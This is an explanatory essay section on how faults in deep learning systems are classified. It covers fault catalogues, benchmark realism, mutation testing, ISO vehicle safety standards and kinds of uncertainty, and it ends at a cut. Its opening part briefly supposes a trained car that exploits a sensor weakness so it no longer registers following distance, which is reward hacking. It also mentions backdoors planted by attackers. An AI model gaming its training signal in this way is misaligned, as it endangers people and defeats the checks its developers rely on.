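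### Does a wrong answer mean there is a bug?

Salay and colleagues argue that faults in a learned component can only raise its error rate. The result is always a wrong output for some input, so analysts can keep the methods they use for ordinary software. Even some strange cases have familiar causes. If a neuron in a working network randomly changes its connections, the fault is in the software that runs the network. If a car's training penalises it for driving too close to others, it might learn to exploit a weakness in its sensors so that it no longer registers the distance, in which case the fault is in the reward that guided the training.

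An overall error rate does not show which groups of people the errors affect most. *Bias Behind the Wheel* (2023) tested eight pedestrian detectors on four sets of images and found a 20.14 per cent higher miss rate for children than for adults. The difference was statistically significant in 30 of the 32 combinations of detector and image set. Analysts can account for this within the usual method by listing "misses children" or "misses wheelchair users" as separate failure modes, but they first have to know about these groups.

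Hashemifar and colleagues argue that a single misclassification does not necessarily mean that a neural network has a bug, because no network can guarantee complete accuracy. In an ordinary program, any difference between the expected and actual output indicates a bug. As signs of a real bug in a network, they cite the eight symptoms of bad training described by Wardat and colleagues, such as a loss that stops falling, and backdoors that an attacker has planted.

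In their taxonomy, Avižienis and colleagues distinguish a service failure, a single departure from correct service, from a dependability failure, which occurs when service failures are more frequent or more severe than is acceptable. Missing the woman is a service failure under any interpretation. Whether the detector also has a dependability failure depends on how often it misses people like her and how badly they are hurt.

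Developers can check how often the misses occur. Suppose the detector misses 3 per cent of people on foot at dusk, and they test it on 100 separate crossings by wheelchair users. Three misses would match the ordinary error rate, so it would be reasonable to argue that no model is perfect. Twelve misses would have a probability of less than 1 in 10,000 if wheelchair users were no harder to detect, so that argument would no longer be reasonable and the developers should look for a specific cause.

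### Repair, investigation and blame

If faults only raise an error rate, any change that lowers the rate is a repair. Pan and colleagues therefore count both retraining and tighter controls on what a system may do as repairs. But the overall error rate can fall while the network still misses wheelchair users, so developers also need to repeat the tests on that group. If a wrong answer need not indicate a bug, developers may reasonably leave an isolated miss alone and instead add a second sensor or lower the speed at dusk.

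Repair does not always require a diagnosis. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2025) compared tools for repairing badly trained networks in *Fault Localisation and Repair for DL Systems*. Random search, which tries different settings without looking for a cause, often did better than the most advanced repair tool from software engineering. Language models did best. In the separate task of locating faults, GPT-4 found 91 per cent on average. None of the methods worked consistently on the larger and more complex networks.

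The two views also lead to different investigations. Salay and colleagues recommend tools that search for faults in the training data and in the way learned components interact, so they expect there to be a fault to find. For Hashemifar and colleagues, an investigation can properly end without finding a bug. That outcome is easy to abuse, so an investigator should accept it only after checking whether similar inputs fail unusually often.

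Sometimes a failure comes from how components interact. Pan and colleagues describe a maintenance assistant that retrieves an outdated procedure. A language model presents the procedure as current, and a technician follows it. The technician's action is wrong, although no single component seems to have failed.

If investigators trace a miss to missing data or bad labels, blame tends to fall on the people who prepared the data. If they find no bug, responsibility shifts to whoever accepted the error rate and released the car. Avižienis and colleagues also distinguish accidental mistakes from those made by people or organisations without the skill for the job, and a board of inquiry or a court may have to decide which kind a harmful mistake was. That decision depends partly on what the developers could have known. Since the results on children appeared in 2023, a manufacturer that checked only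 the average miss rate would find it hard to argue that a large gap in miss rates between groups of pedestrians was unforeseeable.

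## What faults have been found in real deep learning systems?

Most faults that researchers have catalogued in deep learning systems (neural networks with many layers, and the programs around them) are developers' mistakes in preparing data, choosing training settings or connecting parts of a program. Nearly all of them are systematic. The researchers worked from forum posts, code repositories and interviews, so they mainly found mistakes that developers had noticed and could fix. The catalogues contain very little about errors that remain in a carefully built network.

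### A catalogue of 92 fault types

Later catalogues build on *Taxonomy of Real Faults in Deep Learning Systems*, which covers programs that use TensorFlow, Keras or PyTorch, three popular neural network libraries. The researchers read 477 discussions on Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, and 582 bug reports and code changes on GitHub, where developers store and share code. Only 149 of the 1,059 items described a fault specific to deep learning. The rest were ordinary programming mistakes, unclear cases or false hits.

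The researchers then interviewed 20 people who build such systems, starting with an open question about the problems they had met. The interviews added 226 mentions of faults, which made 375 in all. The researchers sorted them into 92 types under five headings:

| Heading | Example | How it shows itself |
|---|---|---|
| Model | A developer gives a network twice as many layers as it needs | The network runs but performs worse than a smaller one |
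| Tensors and inputs | A developer supplies a 5 × 5 array where the program expects 5 × 10 | The program usually stops with an error message |
| Training | A developer sets the learning rate 10 or 100 times too high or too low | Accuracy can change by 10 to 15 per cent |
| GPU usage | The program refers to the wrong graphics processor | The program typically stops when it can't find the device |
| API (the library's functions) | A developer leaves out a call to the library or puts it in the wrong place | The program may stop, or carry on and compute the wrong thing |

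A tensor is an array of numbers, such as an image. Mistakes with tensors don't always stop the program. One interviewee loaded colour images in the wrong layout, with the colour channels first when the program expected them last. The program ran anyway, and the interviewee never understood how.

To check the catalogue, the researchers asked 21 other developers which of 15 groups of faults they had encountered. For 13 of the groups, at least half of the developers said they had. The most common were problems with training data, which 95 per cent had encountered, and 78 per cent of those developers said the problems took a lot of effort to fix. Two-thirds had encountered tensors of the wrong shape, but none of them rated the effort to fix these as high.

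### Forum posts and interviews reveal different faults

The two kinds of source produced very different lists. These are some of the most common fault types, with the number of times each appeared:

| Fault type | Forum posts and code repositories | Interviews |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong tensor shape | 21 | 5 |
| Wrong input shape for a layer | 16 | 2 |
| Wrong use of a library function | 10 | 0 |
| Missing preprocessing of the data | 11 | 22 |
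| Unsuitable network structure | 1 | 15 |
| Not enough training data | 0 | 14 |
| Wrong labels in the training data | 1 | 12 |

A wrong tensor shape usually produces an error message that a developer can post on a forum to ask for help. A developer who is missing 10,000 images has less reason to post, because forum users can't supply them. Of the 92 fault types, 27 came only from the interviews.

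Some of the interviewees were among the most active answerers on Stack Overflow. They agreed that the questions there don't fully represent the problems developers meet at work, and one described "two worlds, completely different worlds". A fault's share of a catalogue therefore depends heavily on where the researchers looked. The interviews are limited too, because the 20 interviewees could only describe faults they remembered and had understood.

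### Silent faults in attention-based networks

The first catalogue mostly predates the spread of networks based on attention, which today's language models use. Jahan, Rajput and colleagues (2025), in *Taxonomy of Faults in Attention-Based Neural Networks*, collected 555 faults in such networks from 2021 to 2024. For each token, an attention layer calculates how much weight to give every other token:

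weights = softmax(QKᵀ / √d + M)

Q and K hold the queries and keys, and d is the length of each key. M is a mask that blocks tokens the network must not use, such as the later words of a sentence it is learning to predict. The softmax function turns the resulting scores into weights that add up to 1.

Just over half of the faults, 292, concerned the attention mechanism and fitted no earlier catalogue. Jahan and colleagues sorted them into seven categories and 25 root causes:

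| Category | Share of the 292 | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Masking | 25.0% | The program applies the mask after the softmax instead of before it |
| Queries, keys and values | 21.9% | The arrays have sizes that don't match |
| Choice of GPU routine | 18.5% | The program switches to a slower routine without a warning |
| Score computation | 13.0% | The formula lacks the division by √d |
| Word positions | 11.6% | The program gives new words the wrong positions |
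| Stored keys and values | 7.9% | One GPU updates the store while another still uses the old values |
| Type of attention | 2.1% | A default setting turns off the type the model was designed for |

Leaving out the division by √d can do damage without stopping the program. If d is 64 and two tokens have scores of 8 and 0, dividing by √64 = 8 gives 1 and 0, which the softmax turns into weights of 0.73 and 0.27. Without the division, the weights are 0.9997 and 0.0003, so the second token contributes almost nothing. Jahan and colleagues note that this mistake can look like overfitting, in which a network learns its training examples too closely. A developer might then spend days collecting more data instead of correcting one line of code.

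About 64 per cent of the attention faults were explicit, meaning they caused a crash or another obvious error. Another 22 per cent were silent, so people could notice them only by inspecting the output. The remaining 14 per cent were latent and appeared only after long use or in rare conditions. One silent fault affected BERT, a language model from Google, when it stored intermediate results to save time. The model did not update the positions of newly added words, so it calculated the wrong attention weights and gave no warning.

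*Hierarchical Fault Detection and Diagnosis for Transformer Architectures* (Jahan, Rajput and colleagues, 2026) describes a fault that is even harder to notice, in Diffusers, a library for image-generating models. One of the library's functions merges three layers into one to save time but leaves the old layers in the program. A common fine-tuning method then attaches to the old layers, so training adjusts parameters that the model no longer uses. Training finishes without an error message, and the only sign of the fault is that the model behaves exactly as it did before.

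The 2025 study also reports that silent and latent faults were about twice as common in attention-based networks as in a sample of 384 faults from older kinds of network. It gives no percentage for the older networks, which makes the comparison hard to check. None of the 384 faults fitted any of the seven attention categories, which is close to true by definition, because a network without attention has no attention mask to get wrong.

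### Bugs in language-model agents

In *When Agents Fail*, Islam, Ayon and colleagues (2026) extended the method to language-model agents. They read 4,341 posts and pieces of code and kept 1,268 that described a bug in enough detail. Most came from Stack Overflow, and the rest came from GitHub and the forums of Hugging Face, a model-sharing site.

The most common type of bug on both Stack Overflow and GitHub was the ordinary logic bug, such as a missing check or a function that doesn't suit the task. Other types are more specific to agents. In a parsing bug, the language model outputs its answer in a form the rest of the program can't read, for example by leaving out a required field. In a model bug, the developer uses a model for a task it can't do, such as generating a picture with a text-only chat model.

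Crashes were the effect of 60.6 per cent of the agent bugs on Stack Overflow and 47 per cent of those on GitHub, while silent failures made up only 1.6 and 5.6 per cent. Islam and colleagues define a silent failure as a task that the agent fails to perform without recording the failure, and they count incorrect output separately. Together the two categories come to about 18 per cent on Stack Overflow and 20 per cent on GitHub, close to the 22 per cent of faults that were silent in the study of attention-based networks. The effect was unknown for 27 per cent of the GitHub bugs.

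Most of these bugs are in the program around the language model. *SelfHeal* (Islam, Raza and Wardat, 2026) examined developers' fixes for 930 agent bugs and found that only 5 to 7 per cent changed the prompt, the text that instructs the model. On Stack Overflow, the most common fix was to add a missing step, such as loading the data. The two agent studies share authors and draw on the same websites, so the second does not independently confirm the first.

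Forums may also be becoming less useful for studying faults. Posts about agent bugs on Stack Overflow peaked in 2023, and Islam and colleagues suggest this may be partly because developers now take their problems to chatbots. Researchers can't search those conversations as they can forum posts.

### What the catalogues leave out

Each catalogue depends on the rules by which researchers selected their material:

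| Study | Sources | Main conditions for including a fault | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Taxonomy of Real Faults in Deep Learning Systems* | Stack Overflow, GitHub, interviews | A forum question had an accepted answer, developers had marked an item as a bug or fix, or an interviewee mentioned the fault | 375 mentions |
| Jahan and colleagues | Stack Overflow, GitHub, Hugging Face | Developers had closed the bug report, a forum question had an accepted answer, or a Hugging Face thread had at least two replies | 555 faults |
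| Islam and colleagues | Stack Overflow, GitHub, Hugging Face | A post gave enough detail, or developers had closed the bug report or fixed the code | 1,268 posts and pieces of code |

These conditions make the descriptions more reliable, since a confirmed fix is good evidence of what was wrong. They also favour faults that are easy to notice. Suppose that developers report a silent or latent fault half as often as an explicit one. Silent and latent faults made up 36.1 per cent of the attention faults, so their true share would be:

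(2 × 0.361) / (2 × 0.361 + 0.638) ≈ 0.53

More than half of all attention faults would then be silent or latent. Nobody knows the real reporting rates, so this only shows how far the published share could be from the true share.

Errors in well-built models are even harder to find this way, because a detector with a good overall score produces no error message for its developers to post. A lack of wheelchair users in the training images would count as unbalanced training data in the first catalogue, but only after someone had noticed the problem.

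The number of catalogue entries for a type of fault also doesn't show how dangerous it is. Wrong tensor shapes that stop the program on its first run are common in the catalogues but will never reach a car, whereas a network trained on mistaken labels may work well enough to pass its tests and enter service. To estimate the probability of failure, engineers would also need to know how often real use triggers each fault.

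Nearly every fault in the catalogues is systematic in the engineer's sense. Even those under "GPU usage" are mistakes in the program's instructions, and replacing the graphics processor would not remove them. The nearest exceptions are cases where an agent stops because the outside service that runs its language model has gone down. However, the researchers searched mainly through programming questions and code changes, where a worn-out chip would rarely appear. The catalogues are good evidence that systematic faults are common and varied in deep learning, but they can't show how common these faults are compared with random hardware failures.

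### How real are the "real" faults?

Researchers who develop tools for finding or repairing faults need examples that they can run. They collect these in benchmarks, which usually pair a faulty program with a corrected one. Jahangirova, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Real Faults in Deep Learning Fault Benchmarks*, examined 490 faults from five such benchmarks and compared them with the forum posts or code changes they came from. They had to exclude 185, for reasons such as dead links, duplicates and posts that only asked how to do something. They then checked the other 305 against four conditions:

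1. The faulty program matches the one in the source.
2. The correction matches the one in the source.
3. The training data are the same as in the source.
4. The training data are realistic, and not, for instance, random numbers.

Only 47 of the 305 faults, or 15.4 per cent, met all four conditions. Defects4ML had the best result, with 29 of 68 faults, and was the only benchmark built mainly to be one. The other four came from studies with other aims, mostly to evaluate the researchers' own tools, so the researchers may have altered faults in ways that happened to suit those tools.

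In one case, a forum user had trained a network to predict the toxicity of chemicals, but it output zero whenever the correct answer was negative, because its final layer could not produce negative numbers. The benchmark's creators arranged a list of correct answers that the user had posted into eight columns and trained the network on that instead of the original data. Their version kept the faulty layer but had no chemical measurements for the network to learn from.

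Jahangirova and colleagues then tried to reproduce the faults. They dropped the two conditions on training data for a benchmark of tensor-shape faults, since such faults don't depend on realistic data. This left 90 faults to try. They ran the faulty and the corrected version of each program 20 times. They reproduced 49 faults, 46 of them consistently. Outdated software prevented 19 of the attempts. In nine cases from Defects4ML, the corrected program did not perform significantly better than the faulty one.

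Part of the difficulty is that about 84 per cent of the 305 faults came from Stack Overflow, where people often post only part of their program and don't share their data. GitHub is the usual source for ordinary software bugs, but developers of neural networks often upload their code only after training has succeeded, so their earlier mistakes aren't recorded there.

A high success rate on these benchmarks is weak evidence that a tool would work on a real project, especially since many of the faults come from very simple tasks. Of the 90 faults with well-known training data, 52 involved MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, which are far easier to classify than street scenes. The four conditions are strict, though, and an altered fault can still be useful for testing a tool.

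### Do seeded faults resemble real ones?

Developers can also create faults on purpose, which is called fault seeding. In mutation testing, they make many slightly altered versions of a program, called mutants, and run their tests on each one. A test "kills" a mutant if it reveals the difference from the original. If many mutants survive, the tests are probably too weak. Mutation testing is meant to imitate developers' mistakes, unlike hardware fault injection.

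Developers can make a mutant of a neural network in two ways. They can change the data or the training program, for example by mislabelling some images, and then retrain the network. Or they can alter a trained network, for example by adding noise to its weights or swapping two neurons. The second way is much faster because it needs no retraining, but *Taxonomy of Real Faults in Deep Learning Systems* contains no fault in which someone changed the parameters of a trained network. Mutants made the second way are more like the effects of corrupted memory than like a developer's mistake.

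The first mutation tools had changes matching only 6 of the 92 fault types in the catalogue. A later tool, DeepCrime, has 24 kinds of change based on catalogues of real faults. Jahangirova and colleagues found that it could fully imitate 20 per cent of the 305 benchmark faults. DeepCrime has no changes for tensor-shape faults and works only with Keras, which explains many of the gaps. It also makes one change at a time, whereas 38 per cent of the benchmark faults combined several changes.

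Ahmed, Makedonski and Grabowski (2025), in *An Empirical Study of the Realism of Mutants in Deep Learning*, tested whether mutants fail on the same inputs as real faults. They used 86 faults from four collections and made mutants from the corrected version of each program. They trained every version five times. For each test input, they recorded the share of the five runs in which the correct network was right and the altered one was wrong. An invented example with four test images shows how they compared the results:

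| Test image | Real fault | Mutant | Smaller value | Larger value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| B | 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 0.8 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| D | 0 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Total | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 2.4 |

The first measure, coupling strength, divides the total of the smaller values by the mutant's total. Here it is 0.6 / 1.0 = 0.6, so most of what reveals the mutant also reveals the real fault. The second measure, behavioural similarity, divides the same total of smaller values by the total of the larger values. It is 0.6 / 2.4 = 0.25, because the mutant does not fail on image B and fails on image D, where the real fault causes no failure.

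These invented figures are close to the best typical results in the study. Most kinds of mutant made before training had a median coupling strength above 0.5, and the best reached about 0.6. Their median similarity was between about 0.15 and 0.25. Mutants made from trained networks scored lower on both measures, with a similarity below 0.2 for every kind of change. Mutants made before training were the most similar to the real fault in 64 of the 86 cases, but making them took days of computation for some programs.

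A test set that catches these mutants therefore has a fair chance of catching a real fault. But because the similarity is low, a mutant is a poor predictor of which inputs a real fault will affect. The study also left out faults that crash the program. Of its 86 "real" faults, 67 came from DeepFD, DeepLocalize and Defects4ML. Jahangirova and colleagues checked 142 faults in these three benchmarks and found that only 42 met all four conditions, so to some extent the study compares artificial faults with reconstructed ones.

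Seeded faults have the advantage that researchers know exactly what is wrong. In a 2026 study, Jahan and colleagues used 52 kinds of change to imitate 45 root causes in seven small language models. They used the resulting 5,556 labelled training runs to train a tool that detects and diagnoses faults. In a trial, 21 developers chose the correct repair 57.1 per cent of the time without the tool and 83.3 per cent of the time with it. Each seeded run contained a single fault, and the largest model had 125 million parameters, so it is less clear how well the tool would handle several faults at once in a much larger model.

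The makers of a pedestrian detector could check their tests in the same way. They could remove every image of a wheelchair user from the training data, retrain the network and run the usual tests. If the overall score hardly changed, they would know that their tests could not detect this fault.

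## Do newer standards place learned errors in a third category?

Newer standards for road vehicles place most learned errors in a separate category, functional insufficiencies. A functional insufficiency is a shortfall in a system's capabilities or specification that causes dangerous behaviour under some conditions, even though nothing is broken. The category helps engineers choose remedies, but it overlaps with systematic failures, even according to the standard that introduced it. The main technical report on AI in safety functions, which covers all industries, stays closer to the older division into random and systematic failures.

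### When the intended function is unsafe

ISO 26262 covers malfunctions in a car's electronics, on the assumption that the intended function is itself safe. ISO 21448 (ISO, 2022) covers driving functions for which this assumption can fail, mainly those that use sensors and complex algorithms to interpret the surroundings. In one of its examples, an emergency braking system on a motorway mistakes a road sign for a car ahead and brakes. Every part may be working as designed, but the system isn't accurate enough to tell the sign from a car.

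The standard divides functional insufficiencies into two kinds. An insufficiency of specification means that the requirements are incomplete or wrong. For example, a cruise control system's following distance may not be properly specified, so the car drives too close to the one in front. A performance insufficiency is a technical limitation, such as a sensor range that is too short.

Harm then develops in four steps:

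1. The car meets a triggering condition, such as a sign that looks like the back of a lorry.
2. The condition activates a functional insufficiency in one element, such as the image classifier.
3. The element produces a wrong or inadequate output, which the standard calls an output insufficiency.
4. Alone or together with the output insufficiencies of other elements, this contributes to hazardous behaviour by the vehicle.

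The sequence resembles Laprie's chain of fault, error and failure, with the insufficiency in place of the dormant fault.

By definition, a network's wrong answer counts as a functional insufficiency only if it contributes to hazardous behaviour or leaves the system unable to deal with foreseeable misuse. Until someone has established that it does, engineers can only call it a "potential" insufficiency. A network that misses only pedestrians who are still far away may therefore have no functional insufficiency.

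### Three kinds of error in ISO/PAS 8800

ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800, 2024) adapts both car standards to AI. It tailors ISO 26262 to address malfunctions and extends ISO 21448 to address functional insufficiencies. It also covers some AI that ISO 21448 does not, such as an engine controller that uses AI to improve performance.

In its description of the scope, ISO (2024) lists "output insufficiencies, systematic errors and random hardware errors of AI elements" as sources of risk. A hardware error can also make a network's output wrong, but that is not an output insufficiency, because the term applies only when a functional insufficiency is the cause. Four invented incidents show how the classes work:

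| Incident | Class | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A particle flips a bit in one car's memory, and the network reports an empty road | Random hardware error | A physical disturbance changed the calculation in one car |
| A program that prepares the camera images swaps red and blue, and the network misreads signs | Systematic error | The program does not do what its design requires |
| The network misses a wheelchair user because the training images contained none | Output insufficiency | The hardware and the code work, but the network cannot do its task well enough |
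| Moisture enters through a cracked lens, and the network misses a pedestrian in the blurred image | Possibly an output insufficiency, with a hardware fault in the camera | The crack blurred the image, and the network copes badly with blur |

The last incident adapts a case from *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a taxonomy of faults in the sensors that observe a car's surroundings. In that taxonomy, a fractured lens that lets moisture condense falls where ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 overlap. A sensor that loses its calibration with age may fall under either standard, depending on the safety analysis.

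The boundary between a systematic error and an insufficiency is also less natural than the table suggests. In *Navigating AI Safety with ISO 8800*, a webinar for engineers, Mickle and Nelson (2025) describe a functional insufficiency under ISO/PAS 8800 as a "systematic safety-related error" of an AI component, caused by a problem in the data, the design or the requirements. On this reading, wrong labels and many of the other mistakes in the catalogues of deep learning faults lead to functional insufficiencies. But an annotator who labels a pedestrian as a lamp post has made as definite a mistake as a programmer who swaps two colours. The two mistakes are classified differently because the annotator's affects the network's parameters, while the programmer's is in ordinary code.

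*Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025) draws much the same boundary. It uses a stop-sign detector as its example and covers only errors from functional insufficiencies of the learned component. It leaves random hardware failures, and systematic faults in the platform that runs the network, to other safety work. Hawkins refers to "classic systematic faults", as did Simkin (2021) in an early description of the planned scope. The word "classic" suggests that insufficiencies are systematic faults of a newer kind.

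The classification may change again. A summary published with ISO's 2024 draft mentioned only two categories, insufficient performance and malfunctioning behaviour. The final version had three, and ISO marked it for revision in February 2026. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence — Part 2*, a proposal that kept the three categories, was abandoned in March. The scope of ISO's *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 1*, a project registered in October 2026, refers simply to "AI errors". Part 1 will define the terms for the whole series, so the committee could still reintroduce the distinction there.

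### The report for all industries

The technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469 stays closer to IEC 61508. It discusses random hardware failures, missing specifications and fault models in separate clauses. It treats the lack of a specification as an obstacle to verification and validation, alongside problems such as limited test coverage. An annex examines how far the software part of IEC 61508 applies to AI.

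The report's main classification covers AI technologies and their uses. According to ISO, the usage level depends on the task the AI performs, and the technology class depends partly on how well existing standards can demonstrate the technology's safety. Existing standards are enough for Class I. ISO/IEC gives a reason for this difference between technologies. Engineers can build a transparent and sufficiently complete model of a component if a known scientific relationship connects its inputs and outputs, but they often use AI where no such scientific model exists.

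Engineers can therefore assign a technology class before anything goes wrong, whereas the three classes in ISO/PAS 8800 describe errors. A pedestrian detector belongs to one technology class, but it can have a memory fault, a software bug and an insufficiency.

Mickle and Nelson expect ISO/IEC TS 22440 to replace the report. Part 3 of this planned specification was a committee draft in April 2026, so national standards bodies could still ask for changes.

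### Different remedies

The main argument for a third class is that functional insufficiencies need different remedies. Burton notes that established software methods are meant to find mistakes such as division by zero. They work for the programs that train and run a network, but they are poorly suited to errors caused by a lack of training data or a change in the surroundings. A reviewer could check every line of code in a pedestrian detector without learning that it misses wheelchair users.

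For such errors, developers have to measure performance against requirements that allow some wrong answers. In Hawkins's example, the detector must find a stop sign on the car's path in 95 per cent of the images taken within 80 metres of the sign. Where there is no sign, it must report none in more than 99 per cent of images. It must also place each sign within 1.2 metres of its true position.

The developers also tell the engineers responsible for the rest of the vehicle about the detector's known weaknesses and the conditions that trigger them. Those engineers can then limit when the system operates. For instance, a program might reject images that are too dark or noisy and put the car into a safe state.

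Such limits can help a lot even if the network stays the same. Suppose that a detector misses 0.1 per cent of pedestrians in clear weather and 5 per cent in fog, and that 1 per cent of its encounters with pedestrians happen in fog. Its overall miss rate is:

0.99 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 0.05 ≈ 0.0015

If the car does not drive itself in fog, the rate falls by about a third, to 0.001. This works only if the car can detect fog reliably and someone has already discovered that fog is a problem.

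A separate class is also useful in calculations. Pai's fault tree for the aircraft braking aid has one event for random hardware failures and another for insufficient performance of the neural network, but none for mistakes in conventional software. If Pai had treated the network's errors like those mistakes, the calculation would have left the network's errors out.

### Why an insufficiency is still systematic

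The difference in remedies justifies a separate set of methods, but it doesn't mean that the cause is of a new kind. A learned insufficiency still fits IEC 61508's definition of a systematic failure, because only a change to the design or the operating procedures can remove it. Retraining a network changes its design, and a ban on driving in fog changes the car's operating procedures.

ISO concedes in the introduction to ISO 21448 that "one could interpret" functional insufficiencies as systematic faults. It says it treats them separately because the measures against them are different and complement those in ISO 26262. This is a reasonable way to divide work between two standards, and functional insufficiencies can still be classed as a type of systematic fault. The distinction matters little for redundancy, because copies of a network share its insufficiencies just as they would share a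 bug.

The remedies that seem distinctive to learned errors can also be applied to conventional software. If a program mishandles 29 February, an operator could limit its conditions of use by switching it off on that day. People would object mainly because the program is easy to correct. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) found its statistical methods "largely applicable" whether or not a component uses machine learning, although learned components need extra care to avoid problems such as overfitting.

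Nolte, Salem and colleagues (2025), in *What's Really Different with AI?*, argue that standards separate AI problems from other problems too strictly. Much of the difficulty arises because developers cannot foresee every situation on the open road, and a car with hand-written rules would face the same difficulty. They accept that some problems are specific to AI, such as labels, class balance in datasets and models too complex for people to understand.

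This criticism is weaker against ISO 21448, because its category of "functional insufficiency" never depended on learning. A radar with too short a range can have a functional insufficiency, and so can a cruise control system with a badly specified following distance. The criticism is stronger against anyone who treats the term as another name for a learned error.

Part of the disagreement is about what "failure" means. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* uses a definition from ISO/IEC/IEEE 24765 under which a system also fails when it cannot perform "within specified limits". A detector that finds stop signs in only 90 per cent of images fails by this definition if it was required to find them in 95 per cent. If nobody set a limit, the same performance is harder to call a failure, and a term for a shortfall in the specification becomes more useful.

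### Driverless cars at emergency scenes

A new name may also make a foreseeable defect sound excusable. A manufacturer could argue that the car needs no repair because nothing in it is broken. All About Industries, a trade publication, describes the approach of ISO/PAS 8800 as a fundamental shift from "error" to "inadequacy", which sounds milder.

Manufacturers have no such excuse under the definitions. ISO 21448 requires that an insufficiency, known or unknown, not create a risk that society would judge unacceptable. Manufacturers also have to consider foreseeable misuse, such as a driver who stops paying attention when supposed to be watching the road. If the camera monitoring the driver fails to detect this, the camera can have a functional insufficiency of its own.

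The US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA, 2026), used the term "functional insufficiency" in a letter to developers of driverless cars dated 8 July 2026. The letter described vehicles that drove into active emergency scenes or blocked ambulances and firefighters, and others that failed to recognise and respond to flashing lights, flares, smoke, fire or traffic cones. The agency's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, applied the term to the inability to handle such situations and wrote that emergency scenes "are not rare or extreme 'edge cases'". He told developers to concentrate their resources on the problem immediately and said the agency would continue to take enforcement action against those that did not address significant safety concerns.

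The letter uses the term for what the cars cannot do and doesn't identify a cause. Perhaps nobody specified how a car should behave near a burning building, or a network recognises flares poorly. Both would be functional insufficiencies under ISO 21448. But if the network recognised the flares and a bug in the planning program discarded the result, the cause would be a systematic fault under ISO 26262. Any of these could leave a car blocking firefighters, so the developers have to find the cause before they can fix it.

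Morrison's point about rarity does not affect the classification either, since the triggering condition for a functional insufficiency can be rare or common. It does affect the failure probability, and makes it harder for developers to argue that the problem was unforeseeable. Fires and road accidents are ordinary in city traffic, so a developer could have specified and tested the car's behaviour around them before putting it into service. The letter gives no count of incidents or miles driven, so it is much better evidence that the problem was foreseeable than of how often the cars fail.

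## Is it better to sort errors by the kind of uncertainty behind them?

Sorting errors by uncertainty helps engineers choose a remedy, but it doesn't determine whether an error is random or systematic. Machine learning researchers distinguish aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from chance or ambiguity in the data, from epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of knowledge. Either kind can underlie what safety engineers call a systematic failure. The usual methods for estimating the two are unreliable, and they miss errors that a network makes with high confidence.

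### Chance and ignorance

The word "aleatoric" comes from the Latin for dice, and "epistemic" from the Greek for knowledge. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, explain the difference with two questions whose answer is either "head" or "tail". The first is how a coin will land. This uncertainty is aleatoric, because nobody can give more than a probability, however many tosses they have watched. The second is what the Swahili word "kichwa" means. Someone who speaks no Swahili may be just as unsure, but this uncertainty is epistemic, because they can look the word up.

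*Fail-Safe Execution of Deep Learning based Systems through Uncertainty Monitoring* (Weiss and Tonella, 2021) gives examples from handwriting. A badly written digit may be a 1 or a 4, and more training can't reveal which the writer meant, so the uncertainty is aleatoric. The Roman numeral IV is clearly a four, but a network trained only on Arabic numerals can't recognise it, so the uncertainty is epistemic.

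Hüllermeier and Waegeman also call aleatoric uncertainty "statistical" and epistemic uncertainty "systematic". These names don't establish that aleatoric uncertainty causes random failures and epistemic uncertainty causes systematic ones, because "systematic" means different things in different fields. In physics, statistical uncertainty shrinks as measurements accumulate, while systematic uncertainty comes from imperfect knowledge of the instruments or the theory. Haußmann, Winterhalder and Ubiali (2026), in *Uncertainty in Physics and AI*, warn against matching the physics terms to aleatoric and epistemic. In their scheme, a detector's intrinsic noise is both systematic and aleatoric, and a parameter that is poorly known because there are few measurements is both statistical and epistemic.

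### Three parts of a classifier's error

Bensalem and colleagues divide a classifier's generalisation error into three parts:

error = Bayes error + approximation error + estimation error

Suppose a pedestrian detector gets 4 per cent of its images wrong. Some images show only a grey blur that could be a person or a post, so even the best possible classifier would get 1 per cent wrong, which is the Bayes error. The best network with the detector's architecture would get 1.5 per cent wrong, and the extra 0.5 percentage points are the approximation error. The remaining 2.5 points are the estimation error, which comes from limited data and an imperfect training procedure.

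The Bayes error comes from aleatoric uncertainty, and the other two parts come from epistemic uncertainty. Bensalem and colleagues call one of these two parts estimation error. Hüllermeier and Waegeman call it "approximation uncertainty" and note that large neural networks are flexible enough to represent almost any function, so it usually makes up most of the epistemic part.

A test measures only the total of 4 per cent. To divide it, developers would have to know how well the best possible classifier does. They can estimate this roughly by checking how often careful people disagree about the same image.

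### Measuring disagreement in an ensemble

Developers can also try to estimate the two kinds of uncertainty for a single image. A common method uses an ensemble, a group of networks trained separately for the same task, and measures uncertainty by entropy. If a network gives "pedestrian" a probability of p, and "no pedestrian" is the only alternative, the entropy in bits is:

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

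It is 1 bit when p is 0.5, and 0 when p is 0 or 1. A widely used formula, which Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position*, examine critically, then splits the total:

entropy of the average prediction = average entropy of the members + disagreement between them

The average entropy serves as the estimate of aleatoric uncertainty, and the disagreement as the estimate of epistemic uncertainty. For an ensemble of four networks, the formula gives these results:

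| Members' probabilities for "pedestrian" | Total (bits) | Aleatoric estimate | Epistemic estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1, 1, 0, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.9, 0.9, 0.1, 0.1 | 1 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| 0.01, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0 |

The average prediction is 0.5 in the first three cases, so the total uncertainty is 1 bit in each. If all four members give "yes" a probability of 0.5, every prediction marks the image as ambiguous. If two give it a probability of 1 and two give it 0, no single prediction marks the image as ambiguous, but the training data did not determine which answer the members would learn.

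### Does the split match random and systematic failures?

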